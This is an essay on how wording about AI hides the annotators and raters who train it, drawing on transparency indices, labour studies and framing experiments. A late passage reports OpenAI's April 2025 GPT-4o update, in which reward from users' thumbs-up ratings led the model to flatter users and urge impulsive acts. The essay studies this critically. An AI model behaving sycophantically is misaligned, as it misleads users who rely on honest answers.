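Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that calling an AI system a "collaborator" gives the machine credit that belongs to the people who labelled its examples. With ordinary software such as Photoshop, he writes, the programmers get credit for the tool and the designer gets credit for the picture, but an AI system has a third contributor, the labeller. By December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration".

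Sarkar is right about where the credit goes, at least for systems that learn from labels. (He thinks nearly all systems do, which overlooks programs such as AlphaGo Zero.) His remedy, calling AI a tool or an instrument, is less convincing. It corrects an exaggeration about the machine, but it doesn't make people think of the labellers.

### Names for abilities that programmers hope for

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the related habit of labeling pieces of code with names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, after the abilities they hoped the code would have. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested renaming the code G0034 and seeing whether programmers could still persuade themselves or anyone else that it understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous early puzzle-solving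 program, would have caused less needless excitement if its name had described how it searched for solutions.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same habit in the field's name. She argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers needed a label to cover very different projects, appeal to a funder, and distance them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

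McDermott was worried about exaggerated abilities, but his test is also useful for spotting missing workers. Suppose DeepSeek had called R1-Zero's training "procedure 34" instead of "self-evolution". Readers would have learned nothing from the name, so DeepSeek would have had to explain the procedure, and any adequate explanation would mention the reference answers. The paper does explain it, but someone who repeats only the name "self-evolution" passes on the impression of autonomy without the explanation.

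Human-like descriptions of AI have become more common in research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this in the abstracts of more than 200,000 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sentence that mentions a model, system or network, and blank out the mention.
2. Ask RoBERTa, a language model that fills in gaps, how likely various pronouns are to go there.
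3. Compare the human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with the non-human ones, such as "it".
4. Count the abstract as human-like if at least one of its sentences favours the human pronouns.

The score for a sentence is:

score = log (probability of human pronouns ÷ probability of non-human pronouns)

Suppose RoBERTa processes the sentence "The model believes the answer is wrong" and gives the human pronouns a total probability of 0.06 and the non-human ones 0.02 (both numbers are invented). The score is then log 3, or about 1.1. Any score above zero counts.

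The share of abstracts containing at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% by December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate archive of more than 50,000 abstracts on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

These figures do not show how often researchers leave out annotators. "The network was trained on a million labelled images" would probably score below zero, although it mentions no labeller. Researchers could also describe their annotators at length and still have their abstract counted because they wrote once that a model "believes" something. The trend is evidence that researchers increasingly write about models as if they were people, but it is at most indirect evidence about the people who train them.

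### Contracts and code names

Subcontracting often leaves a company not knowing who its annotators are, so it can hardly describe them. Shibu reports that some of the contractors who read Meta's chatbot conversations came through a platform called Outlier. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, was one of the companies that found annotators for InstructGPT. A client, a supplier and a recruiting platform may therefore separate the person who uses a chatbot from the person who rates it.

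In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2023) describes how little annotators may learn about this chain. Some of those he interviewed worked for Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, but neither company's website mentioned the other. Projects had meaningless code names, such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", and a person drawing boxes around elbows might not know what the boxes were for. Annotators were told not to discuss their work, though Dzieza points out that most knew too little to give much away.

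Code names and layers of contracts can keep annotators from knowing who their client is and let clients distance themselves from annotators. Katya, the writer who worked through Mercor, could not have complained to the client about her cancelled project, because nobody had told her who the client was. Google could answer questions about dismissed raters by pointing out that they worked for another company. The public has learned about wages mainly from payslips, leaked documents, interviews and surveys. Rewording OpenAI's announcements would not have revealed what Sama's employees took home unless OpenAI had also been willing to find out and publish the figure.

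Some secrecy has good reasons. A developer may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased product, and raters sometimes see private information. Contractors for Meta reported seeing phone numbers, email addresses and selfies in the conversations they reviewed, so a duty of confidentiality protects the users. But a company can keep a user's phone number secret without hiding a rater's pay from the public or the client's name from the rater. The use of such raters is hardly a trade secret either, since Fortune (2025) describes it as common industry practice.

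### People presented as software

On Mechanical Turk, the website that ImageNet's creators used, a client doesn't have to deal with workers individually. The client's program sends a batch of tasks and later receives the answers, each with a string of letters and digits in place of a worker's name. The client writes much the same code to ask a person what is in a photograph as to call a piece of software. Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence".

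Lilly Irani, who studies technology and work, argues in *Justice for "Data Janitors"* (2015) that this arrangement also has financial value. Investors offer better terms to companies they regard as technology companies than to those they regard as suppliers of labour, so a start-up that depends on thousands of workers benefits from keeping them in the background. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, she adds a less financial motive. People who give out work through code can keep thinking of themselves as programmers and innovators, when they might otherwise have to see themselves as managers of something like a factory. Irani also helped create Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers review their clients, which gives workers some of the information that the platform had supplied only to clients.

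Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, popularised the name "ghost work" for such labour in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They studied workers in the United States and India and found people doing many tasks that customers assumed software did alone. They do not expect automation to end this work, because when software takes over one task, companies tend to attempt something more ambitious and again need people for the parts the software can't yet do. Labelling has followed that pattern so far, as the work has moved from identifying cats to writing rubrics, for which companies need lawyers.

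Sarkar similarly argues that technology firms hide workers so that customers will see the product as magical and investors will see it as easy to expand. He compares AI to the automat, a twentieth-century American restaurant where customers took meals from coin-operated compartments in a wall while cooks and dishwashers worked out of sight behind it.

The argument about investors makes economic sense, because a software company can often serve twice as many customers without hiring twice as many people, while a labour supplier usually can't. But that doesn't mean investors always reward concealment. Mercor openly sells access to people, and its high valuation suggests that a labour supplier can attract a lot of money if its workers have scarce skills. Its customers, the AI developers, sell models instead, and the more human work each improvement needs, the less their business resembles ordinary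 software.

Platforms may also have hidden workers behind the interface partly for convenience, and then found that doing so was profitable. A client with 10,000 pictures to label could not correspond with every worker, and would want some way to automate the task even if there were no investors to impress.

### What companies disclose when researchers ask

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In its first edition, in 2023, none of the ten companies was open about data labour. For the second edition, in May 2024, companies disclosed some new information, largely because several stated that they used no human labour to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) still lists data labour among the subjects on which most or all companies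 were opaque.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points to about 41. Part of the fall may be because the researchers replaced or revised most of the indicators and made several stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

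Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, and on these the average score was 31%. Three of the twelve are about data that people produced specifically for the model. They ask for the main sources of such data, the instructions that the workers received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the *Anthropic Transparency Report* and the *IBM Transparency Report* give the answers and scores for those companies, which the table compares with Google's:

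| Company | What it disclosed about the sources of such data | Points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing, apart from a general mention of "human trainers" | 0 |
| Google | Nothing, "for safety and security reasons" | 0 |
| Anthropic | It uses in-house teams and outside vendors; further details are proprietary | 0 |
| IBM | It created no new data of this kind | 3 |

A company can score zero and still disclose something about how its workers are treated. Stanford CRFM notes that Anthropic provides significant information about worker protections, including wellbeing standards for its suppliers, but gave it no point because it disclosed nothing about pay. Google referred to guidelines that recommend paying workers above the local living wage, but did not disclose what the people who worked on Gemini earned.

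Google says it stays silent because detailed information about training data could help attackers manipulate the data. This is a reasonable argument for not publishing the data, and perhaps for not naming every supplier, since an attacker could try to get a job at one. But it doesn't seem to justify withholding raters' hourly wages, which an attacker would have no obvious way to use.

IBM got all three points, as does any company that used no new human-made data, because it has nobody to describe. But "new" means that the company acquired the data specifically for the model. If a developer trains a model on an existing public collection of human ratings, the index counts that as a public dataset, and its questions about labour no longer cover the raters, although they did the same work. A company can also earn the point for working conditions by disclosing that it does not know what they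 are. The index measures candour, as its creators intended, so a company can score highly even if the public can learn nothing about the annotators.

Copyright lawsuits and competition give every developer a reason to keep quiet about data. Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures can't fully explain the secrecy and that much depends on each company's own choice, because AI21 Labs earned 92% of the points for data acquisition while three companies earned none. However, the companies that disclose most sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand to know how a supplier built its model.

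OpenAI's record also suggests that leaving annotators out is a choice rather than a result of how English works. In 2020 it thanked contractors by name in a research paper. In 2025, when it had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world, it disclosed nothing on any of the three indicators.

### Laboratory assistants and calculating engines

Employers left workers out of accounts of the work long before machine learning existed. In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), the historian Steven Shapin describes the assistants of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher known for his air pump experiments. Paid assistants operated the apparatus and made many of the observations, but Boyle's published reports seldom name them and were more likely to mention them when something went wrong. Annotators sometimes get similar treatment. Sarkar cites interviews in which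 AI developers called the people who had collected their data, including health workers and farmers, "lazy" and "corrupt".

Shapin connects the assistants' absence with their status as wage workers directed by a master, who had the authority to speak for the results. The founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, defended a similar arrangement in an interview that Sarkar quotes. He compared annotators to the labourers who built Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper. He said the engineer gets the credit and the labourers get paid, so he saw no reason to think about it further. Sarkar replies that construction is a bad comparison because annotators contribute judgement, and adds that builders may deserve more credit too.

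Charles Babbage's work on mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century is a closer precedent for AI. Simon Schaffer, also a historian, argues in *Babbage's Intelligence* (1994) that the machines could look intelligent only if the workers who built and ran them were out of sight. Babbage depended on the skills of the toolmaker Joseph Clement, and the two quarrelled over who owned the tools and drawings.

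Low status and a wage were enough to keep Boyle's assistants out of the account of his air-pump experiments, even though nobody thought the pump had carried out the experiments by itself. This is evidence against treating "self-taught" as the main reason why annotators are invisible. Boyle's readers gave him the credit, but the phrase may lead readers of a headline about a self-taught computer to credit the computer instead.

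### Readers who know better and workers on display

Even a specialist who knows that annotators exist can't infer from the phrase "preference data" whether they were doctors or students, or how long they had for each answer, and both affect how far to trust the data. Specialists can reasonably object that such shorthand misleads hardly any of them about whether people were involved. An engineer who reads that a model "was trained on preference data" knows that somebody expressed the preferences, and a paper that spelled this out in every sentence would be tedious.

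Research papers often give such details after the abstract, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT's contractors, so it would be unfair to judge researchers by their abstracts alone. But in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues found wide differences in what papers about programs trained to classify Twitter posts documented. They checked, among other things, whether each paper reported who the labellers were and what instructions they had.

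Some platforms, such as Mercor, even advertise that their annotators include lawyers, doctors and mathematicians, because a developer will pay more for a physician's judgement than for an unknown person's. The industry's vocabulary and its use of outsourcing therefore do not inevitably conceal annotators. In the few cases available, annotators from prestigious professions seem to be more visible. A company gains much more by mentioning that doctors checked its model's medical answers than by mentioning that low-paid workers in Kenya read descriptions of abuse.

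### Just Walk Out: training a system or doing its work

Critics sometimes go further and claim that people secretly do the work credited to an AI product. The best-known dispute is about Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Customers pick up what they want and leave, and Amazon uses cameras and sensors to work out what to charge them. The news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review. The story spread in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger American grocery shops. In many retellings, workers in India watched shoppers live.

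Amazon denied this and called the figure of 700 inaccurate. It said the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the system, and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the software could not determine what someone had taken.

These are different kinds of work. Without annotators, a trained model would keep working but stop improving, whereas without the people who decide what is in a customer's basket, some customers would not get a correct bill. Gray and Suri describe a clear case of the second kind, in which an Uber driver has shaved off his beard and the software fails to match his face with the photograph on file. While he waits, a woman in Hyderabad compares the two pictures and decides whether he can work.

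Just Walk Out is harder to classify because the same judgement can serve both purposes. Someone who watches a recording and notes that the customer took two yoghurts settles the bill and produces a labelled example for later training. The dispute is therefore largely about what share of sales people reviewed. If they reviewed 700 in 1,000, they were part of the shop's ordinary running, whether or not they watched live, but if they reviewed only a few dozen, they were handling exceptions, much as a shop assistant helps when a self-service till fails to read a barcode.

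Evidence that contractors shaped a chatbot's answers does not show that anyone is secretly typing them. Raters normally work on a chatbot during training, before users ask it anything, and they could not write replies to hundreds of millions of people within seconds.

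## What the wording does to beliefs about AI autonomy

Some people nevertheless believe that a person in the background writes each of a chatbot's answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, in which 6% of respondents held this belief. Another 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. Only 28% correctly answered that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better, at 27%.

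These figures count against the claim that phrases like "taught itself" have convinced the public that AI is autonomous. Two-thirds of respondents chose the database or the script, neither of which involves learning. But the question was about what a chatbot does when it answers, so it doesn't measure how many people know that raters helped train the chatbot.

A survey also can't separate the effect of wording from everything else people have seen and heard, but an experiment can do this by randomly assigning people to receive different descriptions.

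### Credit for a computer-made portrait

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a neural network, for $432,500, against an estimate of $10,000. Christie's said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", but *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists many people who contributed to it. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, selected, printed and sold the picture, and kept all the money. The code seems to have come largely from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, and the network learned from Renaissance paintings.

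Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments on how people divide credit in such cases. In the first, 127 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read about ELIZA, a program that adds ghostly figures to news photographs. The story also described the crowd who uploaded the photographs, the technologist who wrote the program, the artist who worked with it, and the curator who took the resulting work to auction. In one ending the work sold for $400,000, and in the other a court imposed a $400,000 fine for breach of copyright. Participants rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 7 and answered questions such as how far ELIZA had planned the artwork. Participants who were above the median in how human-like they considered ELIZA gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, while the others gave it 3.03. Everyone had read the same description of ELIZA, so this gap reflects differences between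 readers.

The second experiment varied the description. Some of its 320 participants read about "ImageBrush", software that carries out simple commands for an artist who plans the work. The rest read about "SARA", a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions" its own pictures, while an artist plays a small supporting part. The published test statistics, called t, allow a rough estimate of the size of each effect, assuming the two groups were about equal:

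effect size ≈ 2t ÷ √(number of participants)

For the program's responsibility, t is 2.59, so the effect is 2 × 2.59 ÷ √320, or 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread). If you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the SARA version would give the program the higher rating about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

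| | Responsibility, SARA version | Share of the award or fine, SARA version |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Higher (0.29) | Not asked |
| Artist | Lower (0.38) | Lower (0.60) |
| Technologist | Higher (0.35) | Higher (0.49) |
| Curator | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Crowd | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Critics of human-like language had predicted that it would reduce the responsibility assigned to everyone involved. The artist's share fell, but the technologist's rose. In MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), Epstein warned that such language "may prevent the public from holding individuals responsible for their actions", which fits the result for the artist but not for the technologist.

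The two versions differ in content as well as tone. In one, the artist plans the picture. In the other, the program plans it and the artist helps only a little. Readers who gave the second artist less credit may simply have believed what they read. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of human-like wording from that of the program's more independent behaviour.

The crowd is the group in the story most like annotators, though its members had uploaded pictures, not labelled them. They received the least credit overall, and the wording made no clear difference to their share. But both versions mention them, so the experiment could not show what happens when a description leaves such people out.

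### Blame for bad medical advice

Grammar alone can shift blame onto or away from a person. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, cite an earlier experiment about a fire that began when a woman reached for a napkin. Readers blamed her more if they read that "she toppled the candle" than if they read that "the candle toppled", and other researchers have replicated the result.

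Petersen and Almor tested whether something similar happens with AI. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version the program "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to give good advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

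The averages hardly differ between the two versions. The program got 49.9 in the first and 49.1 in the second. The company got 72.1 and 69.3, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the first version raised the program's share of blame among students with little experience of AI and lowered the company's share among all students. They rely on a statistical model that accounts for experience and handles ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100 better than an average does. The finding about the program could be real, because an increase among some students and a decrease among others would cancel out in the average. The finding about the company is harder to accept, because the company's average and median shares were both slightly higher in the first version.

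They also cite two studies of robots that suggest experience matters. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when its description said that "Paul waits patiently" during their lunch break. Technology students did not, although the two studies used somewhat different methods.

### Trust and belief in a mind

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, found that human-like wording had almost no overall effect on trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote a human-like and a plain advertisement for each product. The 954 participants saw pairs in which one randomly chosen product had the human-like advertisement and the other had the plain one. They chose the product with the human-like advertisement in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51%) when asked which they would trust for their own use, and 50.9% of the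 time when asked which would give its users better results. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split, and with so many choices, an average effect of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely.

In the first round, participants preferred the recommendation services and personal assistants when they were described with verbs of thinking, such as "know" or "decide", but preferred the drones in plain language, at least for their own use. When the researchers moved the verbs of thinking to the tutoring and shopping apps, the preference for those verbs disappeared.

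A reader may distrust a drone precisely because it seems to act on its own, so trust is also a poor measure of perceived autonomy. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer by measuring beliefs about the machine's mind. Some of the 470 participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. All of them then rated from 1 to 7 how far such models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

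People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point for thinking and emotion, and close to zero for bodily capacities such as tiredness. Nine months later, a second study with 604 people produced the same pattern on a shorter list that included free will and intentions. This is the best evidence here that a description can make a machine seem more like an independent agent.

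The wording did not make people trust language models more or follow their answers more often. Viewers of the companion video trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77). In the second study, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The one clear difference was that when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video went along with its answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

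A five-minute video about companionship gives people much more exposure than a headline does. All three videos also gave the same explanation of how language models learn from data, so the study did not compare ways of describing that learning.

### Telling people about the labellers

An experiment by Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, comes closest to a test of disclosure. They showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised facial expressions, and told all of them that volunteers had labelled the training pictures. Some participants then watched a crowd worker label faces, while others saw the labelling page or labelled three faces themselves. Next, about half saw a sample of labels that were all correct, and the rest saw a sample in which half were wrong.

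Participants who saw correct labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale. That higher rating in turn made them more willing to rely on the system, by nearly two points. Who had done the labelling made no significant difference, though Chen and Sundar suspect that the contrast between correct and incorrect labels was so stark that it masked any other effect. After participants saw the system get every white face right and every Black face wrong, correct labels no longer improved their confidence in its competence.

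People can evidently use information about labels sensibly. But everyone in the experiment knew that volunteers had supplied the labels, so we can't infer from it how a system looks to somebody who has never heard of labellers.

Research on authorship suggests that people value human involvement. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises work in which participants rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than "AI", and 13 experiments in which admitting to using AI reduced trust in the person or organisation responsible. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), by contrast, participants thought less of an author they believed had used AI but judged the content no differently. If this preference for human work extends to training, which these experiments did not examine, mentioning annotators might make a system more attractive.

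### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies isolates "taught itself" from other human-like wording. An experiment that did would change only the verb and the mention of labellers, as in these invented sentences:

| | Labellers left out | Labellers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| "Learned" | The program learned to detect skin cancer from 100,000 photographs. | The program learned to detect skin cancer from 100,000 photographs that doctors had labelled. |
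| "Taught itself" | The program taught itself to detect skin cancer from 100,000 photographs. | The program taught itself to detect skin cancer from 100,000 photographs that doctors had labelled. |

Each participant would read one sentence, then say who had decided which photographs showed cancer, whether the program could have learned without them, and who deserves the blame for a missed tumour. If readers of "taught itself" in the left-hand column mention doctors less often than readers of "learned", the phrase itself hides the doctors' role. If both groups mention doctors equally rarely, the problem is that the sentences leave them out, and changing the verb would not help. The bottom right-hand sentence resembles the *Popular Science* article on NETtalk, which first described the computer as having taught itself and later explained the role of the correct answers. Responses to that sentence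 would show whether the later explanation corrects the first impression.

The researchers should repeat the test with a program like AlphaGo Zero, for which "nobody supplied the answers" is the right response. Otherwise they could not tell whether the phrase misleads readers or informs them.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

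Detecting an effect as large as the one on SARA's responsibility, 0.29, would take about 190 people per group, or 760 in all. A single verb probably has a smaller effect than a whole story. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 1,600 people in all, which is expensive but feasible. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of reading one sentence once, while newspaper readers have been seeing the phrase since 1958.

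### Other reasons to think a machine acts alone

A conversation with a chatbot can shape people's beliefs about it without any headline. In January 2026 several news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for producing sexualised images of young girls, or that it was fixing the fault. Ball (2026) recounts in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and that the news agency Reuters had mistaken the output for a statement. xAI had made no such announcement. Some of the journalists probably took the chatbot's text for the company's own words, rather than believing that the machine felt remorse. Even so, *Newsweek* wrote in its headline that Grok had apologised.

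Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Ball that she writes that models are "trained", not that they "learn". She also thinks chatbots can hardly avoid saying "I", because most of their training text is in the first person. That is only part of the explanation, since DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 a first-person style because users liked it. A chatbot can therefore seem independent because the people who trained it made it sound that way.

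About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 people reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Their beliefs about AI depend on their own experience as well as what they read, and that experience can make chatbots seem less clever. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, people who had seen the companion video rated the thinking abilities of language models at 5.83 out of 7 if they had not yet used the chatbot Theta, and 5.41 if they had. But half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves by design, so a better chatbot might well have had the opposite effect.

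Software agents give people another reason to believe that AI is autonomous. Suppose an assistant detects that its user's flight is cancelled and books another while she is asleep. She then knows from experience, not from journalists, that it can act unprompted. But its autonomy in use doesn't show how it learned. People may have labelled thousands of bookings as good or bad to train it. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned without human answers but does nothing until somebody starts a game.

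Some belief in AI autonomy is also correct. For example, a reader who hears that a model has refuted the Jacobian conjecture is right to conclude that nobody gave it the answer. For people who use chatbots every day, direct experience probably affects these beliefs more than the choice of verb in an article, but none of these studies compares the two.

### The opposite mistake

Writers who want to correct the picture can overstate the human role. The American union CWA writes of workers who "perform the human labor behind purportedly automated systems". CWA also explains, accurately, on the same page that these people train, test and maintain AI tools. A reader who remembers only the phrase could easily conclude that the automation is a sham and that people are producing the answers. The 6% of Americans who believe this may have got the idea elsewhere, but reading the phrase would not correct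 them.

Plain wording can also mislead readers. Some participants in the study by Inie and colleagues failed to recognise AI when the description avoided the usual terms. One preferred a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". Another chose an autonomous vehicle believing that "there is both a person driving it and an AI in it", although the advertisement did not describe a person in control.

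Someone who thinks a chatbot can do nothing without its hidden workers will wrongly expect it to stop answering if they go on strike. That person will also underestimate what a model can do where no worker knows the answer, as in mathematics, and may see no reason to worry about an agent that acts when nobody is watching. A writer can avoid these mistakes by stating what people supplied and what the program then does without them. InstructGPT can be described this way in one sentence: "Contractors wrote and ranked answers to thousands of prompts, and the model now answers new ones without them."

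## Who answers for what a trained model does

Once a model works without the people who trained it, it may do harm that none of them intended. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that it can then be unfair to hold anybody responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
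2. Somebody has that control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer determines what it does and describes this in a manual, and the operator relies on the manual when deciding how to use it.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
4. Some of its actions are therefore outside everyone's control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone for them.

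Candles illustrate the second step. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

For the third step, Matthias imagines office-tower lifts that keep adapting to traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the program had changed its own settings since the sale, and that a system learning by trial and error has to make some errors.

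Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. The author of ordinary software can inspect every line of it. The maker of a neural network can't read the weights in that way and has to test the network from outside. If the network also learns while in use, earlier tests may no longer apply. An agent may act where its maker can't see it. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, so it has to find a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter on the debate, names him and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who believe such a gap exists.

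When Matthias looks for someone to hold responsible, he considers the manufacturer, the programmer and the operator. He mentions the trainer of a neural network only when explaining how networks learn. One of his examples is a program that "learns to identify cancer cells" in microscope images, and he never asks who marked the cells.

### How large is the gap?

The most obvious reply is that somebody decided to sell a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. About the cancer program, he writes that society as a whole accepts the risk because it expects the benefits to be greater. That is plausible for a region with no pathologist, but much less so for a company that releases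 a new version of a chatbot when the old one works.

Designers also have more control than the argument suggests, because they choose what the machine learns to achieve. Suppose the lift program can serve 100 passengers in two ways. In the first, 99 people wait 20 seconds and one waits half an hour, an average of 37.8 seconds. In the second, everyone waits 40 seconds. A program that minimises the average will choose the first. If the designer has it square each waiting time before averaging, the averages are 32,796 and 1,600, and it will choose the second. Whoever chose the plain average could have foreseen that somebody might wait a very long time, even though nobody could have predicted that this executive would miss this meeting. Matthias could answer that the lifts would still make mistakes while learning, but a designer can limit those too, for instance by making the program send a lift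 to any call that is five minutes old.

He also asks too much in his first step, where he dismisses statistics about a machine's reliability as no help with responsibility because they don't guarantee that it will work on a given occasion. A drug company that knows one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction can't predict which patient it will be, but it is still responsible for deciding whether to sell the drug and what to tell doctors.

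Another reply is that people can settle in advance who will pay. Car owners buy insurance before anyone knows who will crash, and many legal systems make some businesses pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Matthias mentions insurance and taxes as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, but he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because a duty to pay need not depend on control. Insurance still leaves the moral question open, since a victim may also want an explanation or an apology.

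In the remaining cases, a machine that its makers had tested carefully causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Such cases surely exist, and they resemble ordinary accidents, for which Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it came about.

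OpenAI already trained ChatGPT's model with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to the signals, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect:

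| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score from users' thumbs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if the thumbs count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if the thumbs count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once users' thumbs-up ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favours the flattering answer. In this example, users clicked on answers they liked and an engineer picked the percentage, but nobody decided to reward flattery.

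Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

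OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It wrote that the decision to launch "was the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

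Matthias's argument fits one part of this story, since each change had looked beneficial on its own and their combined effect was hard to predict. But there is little sign of a responsibility gap here. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The staff chose the reward signals and the tests, and they had a warning, if a vague one, before they decided to launch. Unlike with the adaptive lifts, OpenAI could test a finished version before releasing it and bring back the old one afterwards.

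This is OpenAI's own account, and it omits how many testers had doubts and how strongly they expressed them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style". OpenAI wrote only that some of them were more concerned about tone and style. If OpenAI told them to focus on these, it bears more of the blame for what they missed.

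The same article states that GPT-4o "learned this behavior" because of lapses in quality control. "The model learned to flatter" is true, but readers could take it to mean that the fault developed by itself. "The company rewarded flattery" correctly holds the company responsible but suggests that it did so on purpose. A fairer sentence would be "OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which favoured flattering answers, and released it although some testers had doubts."

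OpenAI's wording showed its own role. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI made the model the subject when it wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed towards" insincere answers. But just before that, it wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". A reader could assign responsibility because OpenAI described its decisions, and a different verb for the model would have added little.

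### Models that favour their grader

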